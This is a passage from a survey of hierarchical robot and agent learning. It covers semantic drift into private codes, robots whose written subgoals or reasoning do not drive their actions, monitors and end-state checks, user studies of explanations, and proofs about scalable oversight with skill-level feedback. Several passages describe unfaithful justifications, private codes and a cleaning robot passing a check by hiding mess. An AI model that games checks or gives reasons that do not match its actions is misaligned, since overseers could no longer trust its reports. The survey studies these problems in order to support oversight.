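Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, first studied private codes in a game small enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who can't see the shape, reads the message and pushes a button. They earn a reward if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square. The reward doesn't depend on the message, so the pair could play perfectly with the two messages swapped.

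Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and θ_E the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both use the words normally or both reverse them, so its expected reward is proportional to

θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

Training that follows the slope of this reward changes θ_I at the rate θ_E − ½ and θ_E at the rate θ_I − ½. Suppose the executor starts out understanding the words fairly well (θ_E = 0.7), but the instructor usually sends the wrong one (θ_I = 0.2). The instructor then improves at a rate of 0.2, while the executor gets worse at a rate of 0.3. Jacob and colleagues prove that if θ_I + θ_E starts below 1, θ_E falls to 0, so the executor ends up always pushing blue when it reads "push red".

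The proposed remedy is to have one executor serve two instructors with different tasks. The second instructor plays a game with the opposite rewards, in which a triangle calls for blue. If both instructors start out the same, their effects on the executor cancel out at first. Meanwhile, each instructor learns to use the words as the executor already understands them, which then strengthens those meanings. The proof shows that an executor with θ_E above ½ never drifts under these conditions, but it covers only two messages and agents with one adjustable number each.

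The team then tried the idea in the strategy game that Hu, Gong and colleagues had built, with an instructor that chose among 500 human-written orders. The instructor and executor first learned by imitating people, then trained together with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. One executor trained with a single instructor on the original game, and another trained with three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which.

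To test for drift, the researchers paired each executor with the original instructor, which had only imitated people and so still used the words as people do. They also checked which units the executors built in response to orders such as "build spearman". For each executor, they added up the probabilities of building something else across all unit types, so a perfectly faithful executor would score 0.

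| Result in the original game | Executor trained on one game | Executor trained on three games |
|---|---|---|
| Wins with its own instructor | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Wins with the imitation-trained instructor | 48.4% | 60.7% |
| The same, after three times as much training | 59.2% | 67.2% |
| Total probability of building the wrong unit | 2.98 | 1.98 |

The meaning of "swordman" drifted more than that of other words, towards "spearman". Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that treated "swordman" as "spearman" tended to win more often.

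Training on several tasks reduced the drift but did not remove it. Some of the benefit may have come from extra practice, since the shared executor played three times as many games as the single-game executor, split equally across three sets of rules. When the single-game executor had three times as much training, its win rate with the imitation-trained instructor rose to 59.2%, close to the shared executor's 60.7%. The totals in the last row don't show how often the executor built the wrong unit before the two levels trained together.

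### Do robots carry out their subgoals?

Even robots that learn both levels from human descriptions can fail to do what the words describe. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to write its next step before moving. On familiar tasks, its text was correct 100% of the time, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the text described picking up the soup, but the gripper closed on the cream cheese.

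*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* describes a robot whose low-level policy failed to recognise a screw and grasped something else whenever the high-level policy wrote "grasp the screw". The high-level policy could command it to drop the object, but could not reliably correct the mistake. A command such as "move up and left" would probably have worked better, although an overseer would learn less from it about the robot's purpose.

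Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how often robot models ignore an instruction. They wrote 50 new tasks for the familiar scenes in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. They counted how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, even if the robot then failed to finish the task. They tested π0.5, its predecessor π0, and OpenVLA-OFT.

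| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the object from its training task | Completed the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% |

On the original tasks, the same models had succeeded 94–97% of the time. With no instruction, π0.5 completed 51.7% of them, because the scene alone often indicated what to do. A high success rate on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows its instructions. Researchers gave the instructions in these tests, but a low-level policy would have the same problem if its high-level policy sent an unusual subtask.

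Fang and colleagues' remedy compares the action a₁ that the model proposes with the instruction and the action a₀ that a model proposes without it. The robot then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

where ω sets how strongly the instruction counts. With a separately trained model for a₀, π0.5 touched the named object in 46.3% of attempts. This is a clear improvement, but the robot still missed the named object more than half the time.

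Wu and colleagues check the movements before the robot makes them. At each step, their method samples up to ten action sequences and simulates the result of each. GPT-4o judges whether the final image matches the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar skills. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, the success rate was only 45%, still more than 17 points above the next-best method. The check can't help if all the sampled sequences are bad, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object. The experiments used a simulator to predict outcomes, whereas a real robot would need a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings.

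Others try to improve the match between text and movement during training. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* trains a separate model to score how well a subtask fits the movement, then teaches the high-level policy to prefer text with high scores. The movements were about as accurate as those of a robot trained only on human labels, so the method saved labelling work without a clear gain in accuracy. *RoboAlign* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) rewards written reasoning that leads to accurate actions. Success on LIBERO rose by 17.5%, but that doesn't show that the reasoning describes how the robot chose its actions.

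### Does changing the words change the movement?

A robot's words can match its movements without affecting them, because the robot may derive both from the same camera image. Researchers test whether the words have an effect by changing only the words and checking whether the movements change.

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a two-level robot adapted from π0.5 used its own plans. The robot's high-level policy plans a series of target positions for the arm. The researchers replaced each target with the arm's current position. The resulting change in the robot's movements was only 0.6% as large as the random variation between two runs of the same model, and the robot succeeded on 91.0% of long tasks with or without the targets. An overseer watching the planned positions on a screen would have seen a sensible plan that the robot was barely using.

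The team then fed the target into every layer of the low-level policy. Without safeguards, the robot relied too much on the targets and too little on its camera, and succeeded in only 15% of attempts. The final version adds noise to the targets during training, so the policy has to check them against the camera images. Its success rate rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now reduced it by 7.4 points. The researchers trained each version only once and tested the repair on a single design, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

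A driving model's written decision can have just as little effect on the path it plans. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe a traffic scene, write a decision and then plan the car's path. When they replaced the decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A model trained without images or written reasoning scored 92.92. The models had learned to continue the car's recent motion, which they received as text.

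In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of that motion record, so that a past move to the left looked like a move to the right. The model wrote correct reasoning about the scene but planned a path that followed the false record. Its reasoning contradicted its path in every sample they inspected. The model had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths, but this had not solved the problem.

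Text has more influence on what the agent does in some other systems. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a robot an instruction that named the wrong object, but supplied written reasoning about the right one. The wrong instruction had lowered the robot's success rate, and the correct reasoning raised it by 47.8 percentage points, though the robot still did worse than with a correct instruction.

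The difference may depend on what information the agent has besides the words. In Trinh and colleagues' test, the same scene allowed ten different tasks, so the robot needed the words to know which one to do. Song and colleagues' models could usually predict the path from the car's recent motion. A robot might therefore ignore "grasp the mug" if a mug is always the only object on the shelf, and developers would not find out until someone added another object, such as a glass.

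### Can a written reason fill the gap?

A robot could display a reason alongside a skill's name, as in "grasp the blue mug because it is clean", but the reason might be no more reliable than the name. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves an agent's performance from reasoning that reflects how the agent chose its action. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and plans a path. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether these outputs agreed in about 20,000 driving scenes.

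| Training | Named manoeuvre matches path | Justification matches path | Whole answer consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Added reward for accurate paths | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Added reward for accurate paths and consistent text | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The reward for consistency came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgements. Gemini also scored the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's particular standard of consistency. In an earlier check, its judgements matched those of the majority of human judges on 87–95% of the examples, depending on the question. The paths were about 4% less accurate than with a reward for accuracy alone.

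Foutter and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, an agent whose reasoning determines its actions would pass all their checks. But an agent can also pass if it chooses its actions in some other way and writes a plausible justification. For example, a robot might grasp a clean mug because it is nearest, but say it chose the mug "because it is clean", which is consistent with what it did. Developers could test this explanation by putting a dirty mug nearest and seeing which one the robot takes.

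The researchers ran a similar test by adding hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to images of 66 driving scenes. Their best model's reasoning and path were both appropriate in only 7.6% of cases. This suggests that consistency in ordinary scenes doesn't carry over well to rare ones, though the test doesn't measure everyday driving because the edited images were unlike the model's training data.

### Damage on the way to a faithful ending

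*SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark that checks for hazards before, during and after a task, uses the term "unsafe success" for when a robot completes its task in a hazardous way. *OopsieVerse* (2026) tested NVIDIA's robot model GR00T on simulated household tasks and found that it often caused damage even when its success rate was high. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested 24 robot policies and also found unsafe behaviour that success rates don't show. Clutter makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause. In *RoboPRO* (2026), robots had collision rates of 9–15% even in tidy scenes, hitting furniture or other objects involved in the task.

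Designers can reduce this damage by adding constraints that operate while a skill runs. *VLA-Stem* (2026) adds a separate safety policy that steers a robot arm around obstacles. In tests on a real arm, with 15 trials for each task and situation, collision rates fell from 73–100% to 20–40%. Success rates rose from 0–20% to 47–60% because the arm could get past the obstacles.

*CoFreeVLA* (2026) estimates the risk of a collision in the next few moments and blocks movements that look too dangerous. Average success on five two-armed tasks rose from 45% to 61%. But a fixed risk limit can be too cautious when the task requires the robot to get close to something. With such a limit, a robot handing someone a mug might stop before the person can reach it.

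### Which remedy addresses which failure?

| Remedy | Unfinished skill | Bad route | Private code | Missing reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the low-level policy | No | No | Prevents the low level's part | No |
| Give each skill its own reward | Helps in training | Only if the reward penalises the damage | Makes it less likely | No |
| Check the end state | Yes, if the check is reliable | Only if it looks for lasting damage | Detects it | No |
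| Add constraints inside the skill | No | Yes, for the harms they cover | No | No |

If Fang and colleagues' robots had frozen low levels, like Ahuja and colleagues' agent, they would go on reaching for the familiar object.

Separate rewards, like those in NEXUS, work during training, so they don't show an overseer whether the skill has succeeded this time. Another option is to penalise the high-level policy when the low level misses a subgoal, so that it chooses subgoals the low level can reach.

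End-state checks are the most useful of these remedies for keeping a display accurate, because they test the name each time the skill runs. The monitor in *CycleVLA* (2026) sends a robot back to an earlier subtask when it detects signs that the robot is handling the wrong object or doing the wrong subtask. An overseer who saw "grasp the mug" change back to "reach for the mug" would know that something had gone wrong.

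An end-state check is less useful for catching a robot that reaches the right result in a harmful way. Wu and colleagues' check uses a starting image, the predicted final image and the written step. It would miss excessive force on a cupboard door, and it might pass a broken glass because it tests only whether the robot completed the step. The mug robot would also need a limit on force.

Making the choice of skill readable helps more than the four remedies when the overseer doesn't know why the agent chose a skill, because none of them supplies that reason. In the symbolic version of NEXUS, the overseer can read the rule that selects a skill, and that rule is the actual reason for the choice. If the mug robot's rule were "take the nearest mug", the overseer could read it and object before the nearest mug was a dirty one.

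## Do people understand agents better at the level of skills?

A faithful name is useful only if it helps the overseer understand the agent. Psychologists have good evidence that people think about action in units much like skills. Few researchers have tested whether such units help people understand an artificial agent, and their results are mixed.

### How people divide up activity

To study how people divide activity into events, psychologists often show them a film and ask them to press a button whenever one meaningful event ends and another begins. According to *Temporal dedifferentiation of neural states with age during naturalistic viewing*, different people place the boundaries in similar places, and each person is consistent over time. People whose boundaries match other people's tend to remember the film better.

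People can split an event into smaller events. *Organisation of event files* gives the example of making tea, which includes opening a cupboard, taking out a cup, adding a tea bag and filling the kettle. In an experiment in *IBES*, participants divided one recorded task into 4.6 segments on average when they looked for large units and 12.0 when they looked for small ones. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports that the boundaries of large and small units also line up in time. A display that let an overseer switch between "fetch the mug" and the five skills inside it would fit the way people divide events.

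According to event segmentation theory, viewers keep a mental model of the current event and use it to predict what comes next. When the predictions fail, they perceive a boundary between events and update the model. If this is right, an overseer is worst at predicting what the mug robot will do when it switches skills, so the name of the next skill is most useful then.

People also plan in subtasks. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, used the options framework to work out which subtasks would be most useful to someone who has to find the shortest route between any two places. They score a hierarchy by

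E = ∏ 1/nᵢ

where i runs over the steps of all the shortest routes and nᵢ is the number of possibilities the planner had to choose among at step i. If a subtask that the planner has already worked out covers the step, nᵢ is 1 and the step costs nothing. But each subtask also makes the remaining choices harder. At a place with three neighbours, a fresh choice multiplies the score by 1/3 if there are no subtasks, and by 1/5 if two subtasks can start there. The best hierarchy therefore has a few subtasks that many routes share, and these usually lead to bottlenecks such as doorways.

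Solway and colleagues then tested whether people find the same bottlenecks. Forty participants learned the layout of a ten-location town by memorising only which locations were next to each other. Before making any deliveries, they chose a site for a bus stop that they could reach from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, they picked the two bottleneck locations as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. In a second experiment, ten people listed the locations on a route in any order and tended to name the bottleneck first. In a third, 21 people judged whether a location was on a route and answered faster when it was the bottleneck.

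The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one of which passed through more of the puzzle's natural regions. Seventeen of the 35 participants usually chose the solution that passed through fewer regions, and seven usually chose the other. A later paper, *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposes that people also consider how much effort planning requires.

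These findings explain why "open the cupboard" is easier to think about than 150 motor commands, but they don't show that an agent's skills match the units a person sees. *Episodes, events, and models* points out that people have to infer when a meeting starts and ends because no directly observable cue marks either. They would probably divide a robot's movements into events too, even if its learned options began and ended at different points. Poorly chosen subtasks can also slow learning. In a simulation by Solway and colleagues, an agent with subtasks that led to the corners of rooms learned much more slowly than one without subtasks.

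### Four outcomes that studies can measure

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gyevnar and Towers criticise researchers for routinely evaluating explanations without consulting people. Those who do often ask participants only how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. These answers record opinions and do not show whether the explanation helped with a task.

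At least four outcomes matter for a skill interface:

| Outcome | What a researcher would measure with the mug robot |
|---|---|
| Preference | Whether people choose a display of skill names over a display without them |
| Trust | Whether people are willing to leave the robot to work alone |
| Prediction | Whether people can tell what the robot will do next |
| Error detection | Whether people notice that the robot is about to take the cracked mug |

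A good result on one outcome doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. People may prefer a display because it is pleasant to read. More trust is helpful if the robot deserves it, but otherwise it may lead people to watch less carefully. Someone might correctly predict that the robot will take the blue mug but not notice that the mug is cracked. Error detection is closest to the purpose of oversight, because an overseer can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed.

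### Capabilities compared with keystrokes

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) makes the most direct comparison of high-level and low-level descriptions. Its agent plays a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero has to defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door. The agent's primitive actions are keystrokes.

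The method describes what the agent can do without examining its internals. It starts with a list of terms that people understand, such as "next to" and "has the key". The agent then solves random tasks, and the method records each change in those terms as a possible capability. To find out when a capability applies, it tests whether the agent can get from one situation to another. In the resulting description, defeating the monster requires the player to be next to an undefeated monster, and leaves the monster defeated. These conditions resemble an option's initiation set and termination condition, except that the method infers them from the agent's behaviour.

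The researchers recruited 108 people and randomly divided them into two groups. After quality checks, they analysed results from 41 people who had read descriptions of the keystrokes and 43 who had read descriptions of six capabilities. In each of five questions, participants saw two pictures of the game and had to choose the sequence that would get the agent from one to the other. The capability group was faster on all five questions, with p-values below 0.05, and also gave more correct answers.

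Part of this gain may come from the capability group having an easier question. That group chose among sequences of capabilities, while the keystroke group compared sequences of a dozen or more key presses. The keystroke group also had to keep track of which way the hero was facing, since the same key press either turns the hero or moves it. A fairer test would ask both groups the same question with the same options, such as whether the hero will be carrying the key ten seconds from now.

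The questions also tested whether people knew what the agent could do, not what it would choose to do. Someone might know that the mug robot can open the cupboard and still not know whether it will. The test agents used hand-written policies or a search algorithm, so none had learned skills through hierarchical reinforcement learning.

The study also tested how well people can name a capability. Participants in the capability group read each description and chose one of eight short phrases for it, which the survey then used as that capability's name. Everyone chose the right phrase for four of the six capabilities. But 9% labelled going to the door as going to a wall, and 16% labelled picking up the key as breaking it, even though they had just read accurate descriptions. Developers who ask people to name discovered skills should therefore check whether several people choose the same name.

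### What people like and what helps them predict

In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), Nigro, Gunes and colleagues studied a robot that talks with groups of people. One version chooses whom to address and what to say in a single decision. The hierarchical version first decides whether to address one person or the whole group, then whether to start a topic or respond to one, and finally what kind of utterance to make, such as a question or an answer. These levels are categories of a single utterance rather than skills that run for many time steps, so the study is only indirect evidence about skill names.

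Twenty people watched short videos of the robot and read explanations based on the two versions. When they saw both explanations of the same moment, they chose the hierarchical one in 45 of 80 judgements and the flat one in 23. They judged both equally good in seven cases and rejected both in five. The preference was significant (p = 0.014). But when people rated their satisfaction with each kind of explanation separately, the averages were 3.59 for hierarchical and 3.34 for flat, and the difference was not significant.

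Neither kind of explanation helped people predict the robot's behaviour. In one task, the video stopped just before the robot spoke, and participants read an explanation with the answer hidden. They guessed whom the robot would address and what kind of thing it would say about as accurately as they did with no explanation. Nigro and colleagues suggest the task may have been too hard, since several responses are often reasonable in a conversation. With only 20 participants, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

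Twelve other people talked with the robot in pairs and tried both versions. They rated the hierarchical version slightly higher on all six questions, but none of the differences was significant.

Explanations improved predictions in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Guo and colleagues. The agents searched a building for victims and cleared rubble. The researchers trained a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no tests, to imitate an agent. For each action, a language model then turned the relevant path through the tree into an explanation in plain English.

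Twenty-nine people predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. With the new method's explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation. If someone would otherwise be right half the time, this would raise their accuracy to 80%. The new explanations helped about as much as those written by a human expert, and much more than two alternatives, one based on examples of the agent's past behaviour and one that only put the path through the tree into words.

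The literal version of the path contained the same tests as the better explanation, but people found it harder to use. An overseer who can read every rule that selects a skill may likewise need a clearer account of what the rules mean in the current situation.

People's preferences did not match how much each explanation helped them:

| The new explanations compared with | Accuracy of predictions | Preference |
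|---|---|---|
| Explanations from past behaviour | Much better | No significant difference |
| The path put directly into words | Much better | People preferred the new ones |
| A human expert's explanations | No significant difference | People preferred the expert's |

In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation based on past behaviour didn't fit the agent's strategy, but had liked it at least as much as the other kind because it could have been true of some other agent. Developers who chose between the two kinds by asking people which they liked could easily have picked the one that was much worse for prediction.

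Language models also sometimes invent facts, and participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented content. The invented content did not significantly affect the accuracy of their predictions, but a false reason, such as the mug robot's "because it is clean", can still mislead people about later actions even when they predict the next one correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent invented content instead of relying on users to find it.

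Their tests of the explanations themselves show how such errors can arise. An agent that was exploring and one that was going to clear rubble would sometimes make the same move. Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to explain the move as an attempt to clear rubble. When the agent was in fact exploring, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in none of 20 cases, compared with 90% when it had the path. A person who sees only a robot's movements might make the same mistake by assuming the robot has the purpose they would have had.

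Explanations of the present goal are also less useful when the agent is about to reach it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 predict an agent's next action from explanations it had written. When a rubble-clearing agent was one step from its goal, predictions based on the path were right only 40% of the time, compared with 65% without any information about the agent's behaviour. The path covered only the current goal, not the next one. A skill display may have the same weakness at the end of each skill, when event segmentation theory suggests that people need the most help. Showing the next planned skill as well as the current one could fix this.

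An earlier study measured only which explanations people preferred. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, showed 82 people explanations of an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. People preferred explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of single actions. But the researchers note that the best single action was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless.

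### Very few studies of hierarchical agents

Researchers have hardly tested how well people understand hierarchical reinforcement learning agents. Saulières classes hierarchical policies as inherently understandable, but that describes how they are built and is not a finding about people. Emunds and colleagues argue that the few conditions in NEXUS's rules fit easily within human working memory, which they put at about seven items, but they have not yet run a user study.

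A rare exception is *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), by Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues. They built a hierarchical agent for Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve as many soups as they can. Its high-level policy chooses among subtasks such as "pick up onion from counter" and "serve soup", and its low-level policy moves the character. The researchers thought people would find such an agent easier to understand because it would concentrate on recognisable jobs.

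Participants played 80-second rounds with different agents and compared them. Teams with the hierarchical agent scored over 18% more than teams with flat agents. People also preferred the hierarchical agent and rated it as more fluent, trustworthy and cooperative.

This is good evidence that a hierarchy can make an agent a better teammate. It is weaker evidence that a hierarchy makes the agent easier to understand, because people may have trusted the agent more for helping them score more. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare hierarchical and flat agents that perform equally well, or pause the game and ask players what their partner will do next. The players' job also differs from an overseer's, since they have to coordinate with the agent rather than notice when it is doing the wrong thing.

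### How to test error detection

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study design that comes closer to error detection. The researchers gave 37 of 70 participants explanations of an agent's behaviour. They aimed to measure whether the explanations helped people recognise the causes of the agent's failures, and treated satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate outcomes. But an overseer must first notice that something went wrong, which someone looking for the cause of a failure already knows.

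Researchers could test this with recordings of the mug robot. They would tell participants what the robot should do and that the blue mug is cracked, then ask them to press a key as soon as they saw a problem. One group would see only the video. A second would also see the name of each skill as it began. A third would see the video with captions describing the movement, such as "arm moving left", to check whether any benefit comes from the skill names or just from words on the screen.

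The recordings should include three kinds of mistake, because skill names probably won't help equally with all of them:

| Mistake | Skill name on the display | What the robot does | Likely effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | "Grasp the blue mug" | Reaches for the cracked mug | Helps people notice early |
| Bad route | "Open the cupboard" | Opens the door but pushes a glass towards the edge | Little help, and reading it may distract people |
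| False name | "Grasp the mug" | Reaches for the sugar bowl | May expose the mistake or falsely reassure people |

Researchers would also have to count false alarms, since a person who presses the key in every recording will catch every mistake. A standard measure that takes this into account is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of faulty recordings in which people press the key, F is the share of good recordings in which they do so, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling faulty recordings from good ones.

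Suppose people who see only the video catch 60% of mistakes and raise false alarms in 20% of good recordings. Their d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. If people who see skill names catch 80% but raise false alarms in 40%, their d′ is also about 1.1. They object more often but are no better at telling mistakes from good recordings. If they catch 80% and still raise false alarms in only 20%, their d′ is about 1.7, which means the names help them tell the two apart.

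The time of each key press matters too, since someone who notices the cracked mug half a second before the robot grasps it will probably be too late to step in. Mistakes should be rare, perhaps three in 30 recordings, because people who expect a mistake every minute will watch more closely than people whose robot usually works.

Such a study would need many more people than most of those described above. Suppose skill names raise the share of mistakes that people catch from 60% to 75%. If everyone saw one mistake of each kind, researchers would need about 150 people in each of three groups, or about 450 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

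## How can people give feedback and state preferences at the level of skills?

An overseer may understand exactly what a robot is doing and still want it to do something else. To change its behaviour through training, they have to judge examples of its work, which takes a long time when the tasks are long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally it would learn from someone who had spent a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody has that much time for every training run. Developers have to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot could pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. The problem of supervising such tasks with limited human time is called scalable oversight.

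Amodei and colleagues suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning as one solution. Because the top-level agent makes only a few decisions, it might learn from occasional human judgements. As in the feudal design, it would reward the agents below it for completing its requests, which could provide plenty of feedback without further human effort. Amodei and colleagues warned in a footnote that lower-level agents may act against the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may act against the person's. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) later listed a more demanding version as a research direction, in which people could oversee every level of the hierarchy in real time.

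### Judging a long task in short pieces

*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) turned the informal 2016 proposal into a mathematical model and proved how well an agent can learn in it. A task in the model consists of H_h skills that each last H_l primitive actions, so it takes H_h × H_l steps. In the model, a person can reliably judge a sequence of at most max(H_h, H_l) steps, which is enough for one run of a skill or for the list of chosen skills, but not for all the primitive actions together. The paper's example is a reader who can't reliably rate the whole of a long essay but may still be able to rate its outline and each of its arguments.

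For the mug robot's 1,200 commands, the way the task is split determines how much a person must be able to judge at once:

| Split | Longest sequence to judge | Length at ten commands a second | Subgoals in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 skills of 240 commands | 240 steps | 24 seconds | 5 |
| 30 skills of 40 commands | 40 steps | 4 seconds | 30 |

The second split is close to the best possible, because the larger of the two numbers is smallest when both are near √1,200, or about 35. But it requires 30 well-chosen subgoals instead of five, and an overseer following the robot live would have to read a new name every four seconds.

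### Scoring one skill at a time

In the simpler version of the model, the person gives numerical scores. Each step of a skill earns a score r between 0 and 1, and the low-level policy receives the reward

r(s, a) + κ · 1[this is the skill's last step and s is the subgoal]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so κ is a bonus for ending the skill in the right place. κ must be at least 2 × H_h × H_l, which is 2,400 for the mug robot.

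Without the bonus, the robot might learn to earn high scores by approaching the cupboard smoothly but leave the door shut, which would ruin the rest of the task. In the five-skill split, perfect scores for one skill add up to 240. With κ at 2,400, the robot would lose that much on average if it became ten percentage points less likely to reach the subgoal. If the best policy still doesn't reach the subgoal every time, the method requires a larger κ.

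The bonus also saves the person from having to judge how good it is for a skill to end in a particular place, because the subgoal defines a good ending in this model. Otherwise, they would have to work out how the rest of the task would go from there.

The agent learns by repeating four steps:

1. For each skill, it averages the scores from past runs and adds an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for skills it has rarely tried.
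2. It plans backwards from the end of the task, assuming that every skill will reach its subgoal, and chooses the skills with the highest total.
3. It carries out the skills, and the person scores each run.
4. The low-level policies learn from the scores and the bonus, while the high-level policy uses the sum of each skill's scores as its reward.

The person only has to score individual skills, not the whole plan, because all the scores are on the same scale. If taking a mug from the cupboard scores 180 and taking one from the dishwasher scores 150, the high-level policy can compare the two and add either number to the scores of the skills that follow.

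### Why errors add up instead of multiplying

Yan and Lipton measure errors as regret, the return the agent loses while learning compared with the best policy that reaches all its subgoals. They prove that total regret is at most about the sum of the regrets for the separate skills, plus a smaller term for chance.

A skill can reduce the return by earning low scores itself or by ending in the wrong place. A wrong ending can reduce the return by at most what the agent could have earned in the rest of the task. Since κ is larger than that, the skill's own regret already covers the loss, and the calculation doesn't have to track the loss through later skills.

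Suppose each of five skills loses 10 points. If the losses add up, the total is 50. If they compounded so that each skill lost twice as much as the one before, the losses would be 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, or 310 in total.

Additive errors still grow with the number of skills, and so does the chance that at least one skill in the task has an unfaithful name. More training helps, but with diminishing returns. With the standard learning method that Yan and Lipton use as an example, the bound on the average loss per run is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs.

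The large bonus has a drawback for safety. A broken glass can lower the score for a 240-step skill by at most 240 points, while missing the subgoal lowers it by at least 2,400. If there is a careful way to open the cupboard, the robot should learn it. But if the door is jammed and can only be opened by breaking something, this reward favours doing so over giving up. The proof only partly avoids such conflicts, because it assumes that the robot can always reach the subgoal, but not that it can do so without damage.

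### Why comparisons within a skill are not enough

Developers often ask people which of two attempts is better instead of asking for a score. In the usual model of such comparisons, the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B depends on the difference between their values:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If people compare only attempts at the same skill, the agent may never find out which skill to choose. Yan and Lipton prove this by constructing two situations in which people would give identical answers although the best choice of skill is different. A version for the mug robot might look like this:

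| Attempt | Value if the clean mugs are in the cupboard | Value if the clean mugs are in the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard, careful | 13 | 3 |
| Cupboard, careless | 11 | 1 |
| Dishwasher, careful | 3 | 13 |
| Dishwasher, careless | 1 | 11 |

The careful attempt at a skill is always worth 2 points more than the careless one, because the 10 points for a clean mug cancel out. People therefore prefer it 88% of the time, whether the clean mugs are in the cupboard or the dishwasher. A million such comparisons would teach the robot to be careful but not where to get the mug, and whichever place it chose would be wrong in one of the two situations. One comparison between a cupboard attempt and a dishwasher attempt would almost certainly show which place is right.

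Sometimes comparisons within skills are enough. If the cupboard held both clean and dirty mugs, people's choices between two cupboard attempts would reveal how much they value a clean mug. The robot could then use that value to judge the dishwasher too. Yan and Lipton show that when comparisons within skills cover everything that matters for choosing between skills, not asking about plans is more efficient.

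### Judging the plan or the robot's ability to carry it out

When people compare a robot's plans, they need to know how well the robot will carry them out. Suppose it could take someone's favourite mug from a high shelf or an ordinary mug from the counter. A person who assumes perfect execution would choose the favourite mug, but would switch to the ordinary one on learning that the robot drops half the mugs it takes from the high shelf.

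Yan and Lipton analyse two ways a person can judge a robot's plan. Judging the plan as the robot would carry it out now gives the robot accurate information, but the person has to know how good every skill is and keep up as the skills improve. Judging the plan as if the robot would carry it out perfectly is easier, but the answers don't match what the robot will do. This mismatch shrinks as the skills improve.

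In the table, N_l is the number of comparisons within skills and N_h is the number between plans. The middle column shows how fast the bound on the agent's error falls.

| What people judge | Error bound | Comparisons within skills needed to halve their part of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, and plans as currently executed | N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Skills, and plans as if executed perfectly | N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2) | 16 times as many |
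| Skills only, where that is enough | N_l^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

A team that had collected 1,000 comparisons within skills would therefore need 4,000 in one case and 16,000 in the other. These figures come from worst-case guarantees, so the difference could be smaller in practice.

Yan and Lipton suggest that an AI assistant could tell people how well the skills currently work. A simpler option would be to show each skill's success rate next to its name, as in "take the mug from the high shelf (50%)". Developers would already have these numbers if they had measured how often each skill does what its name says.

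### What the proofs assume

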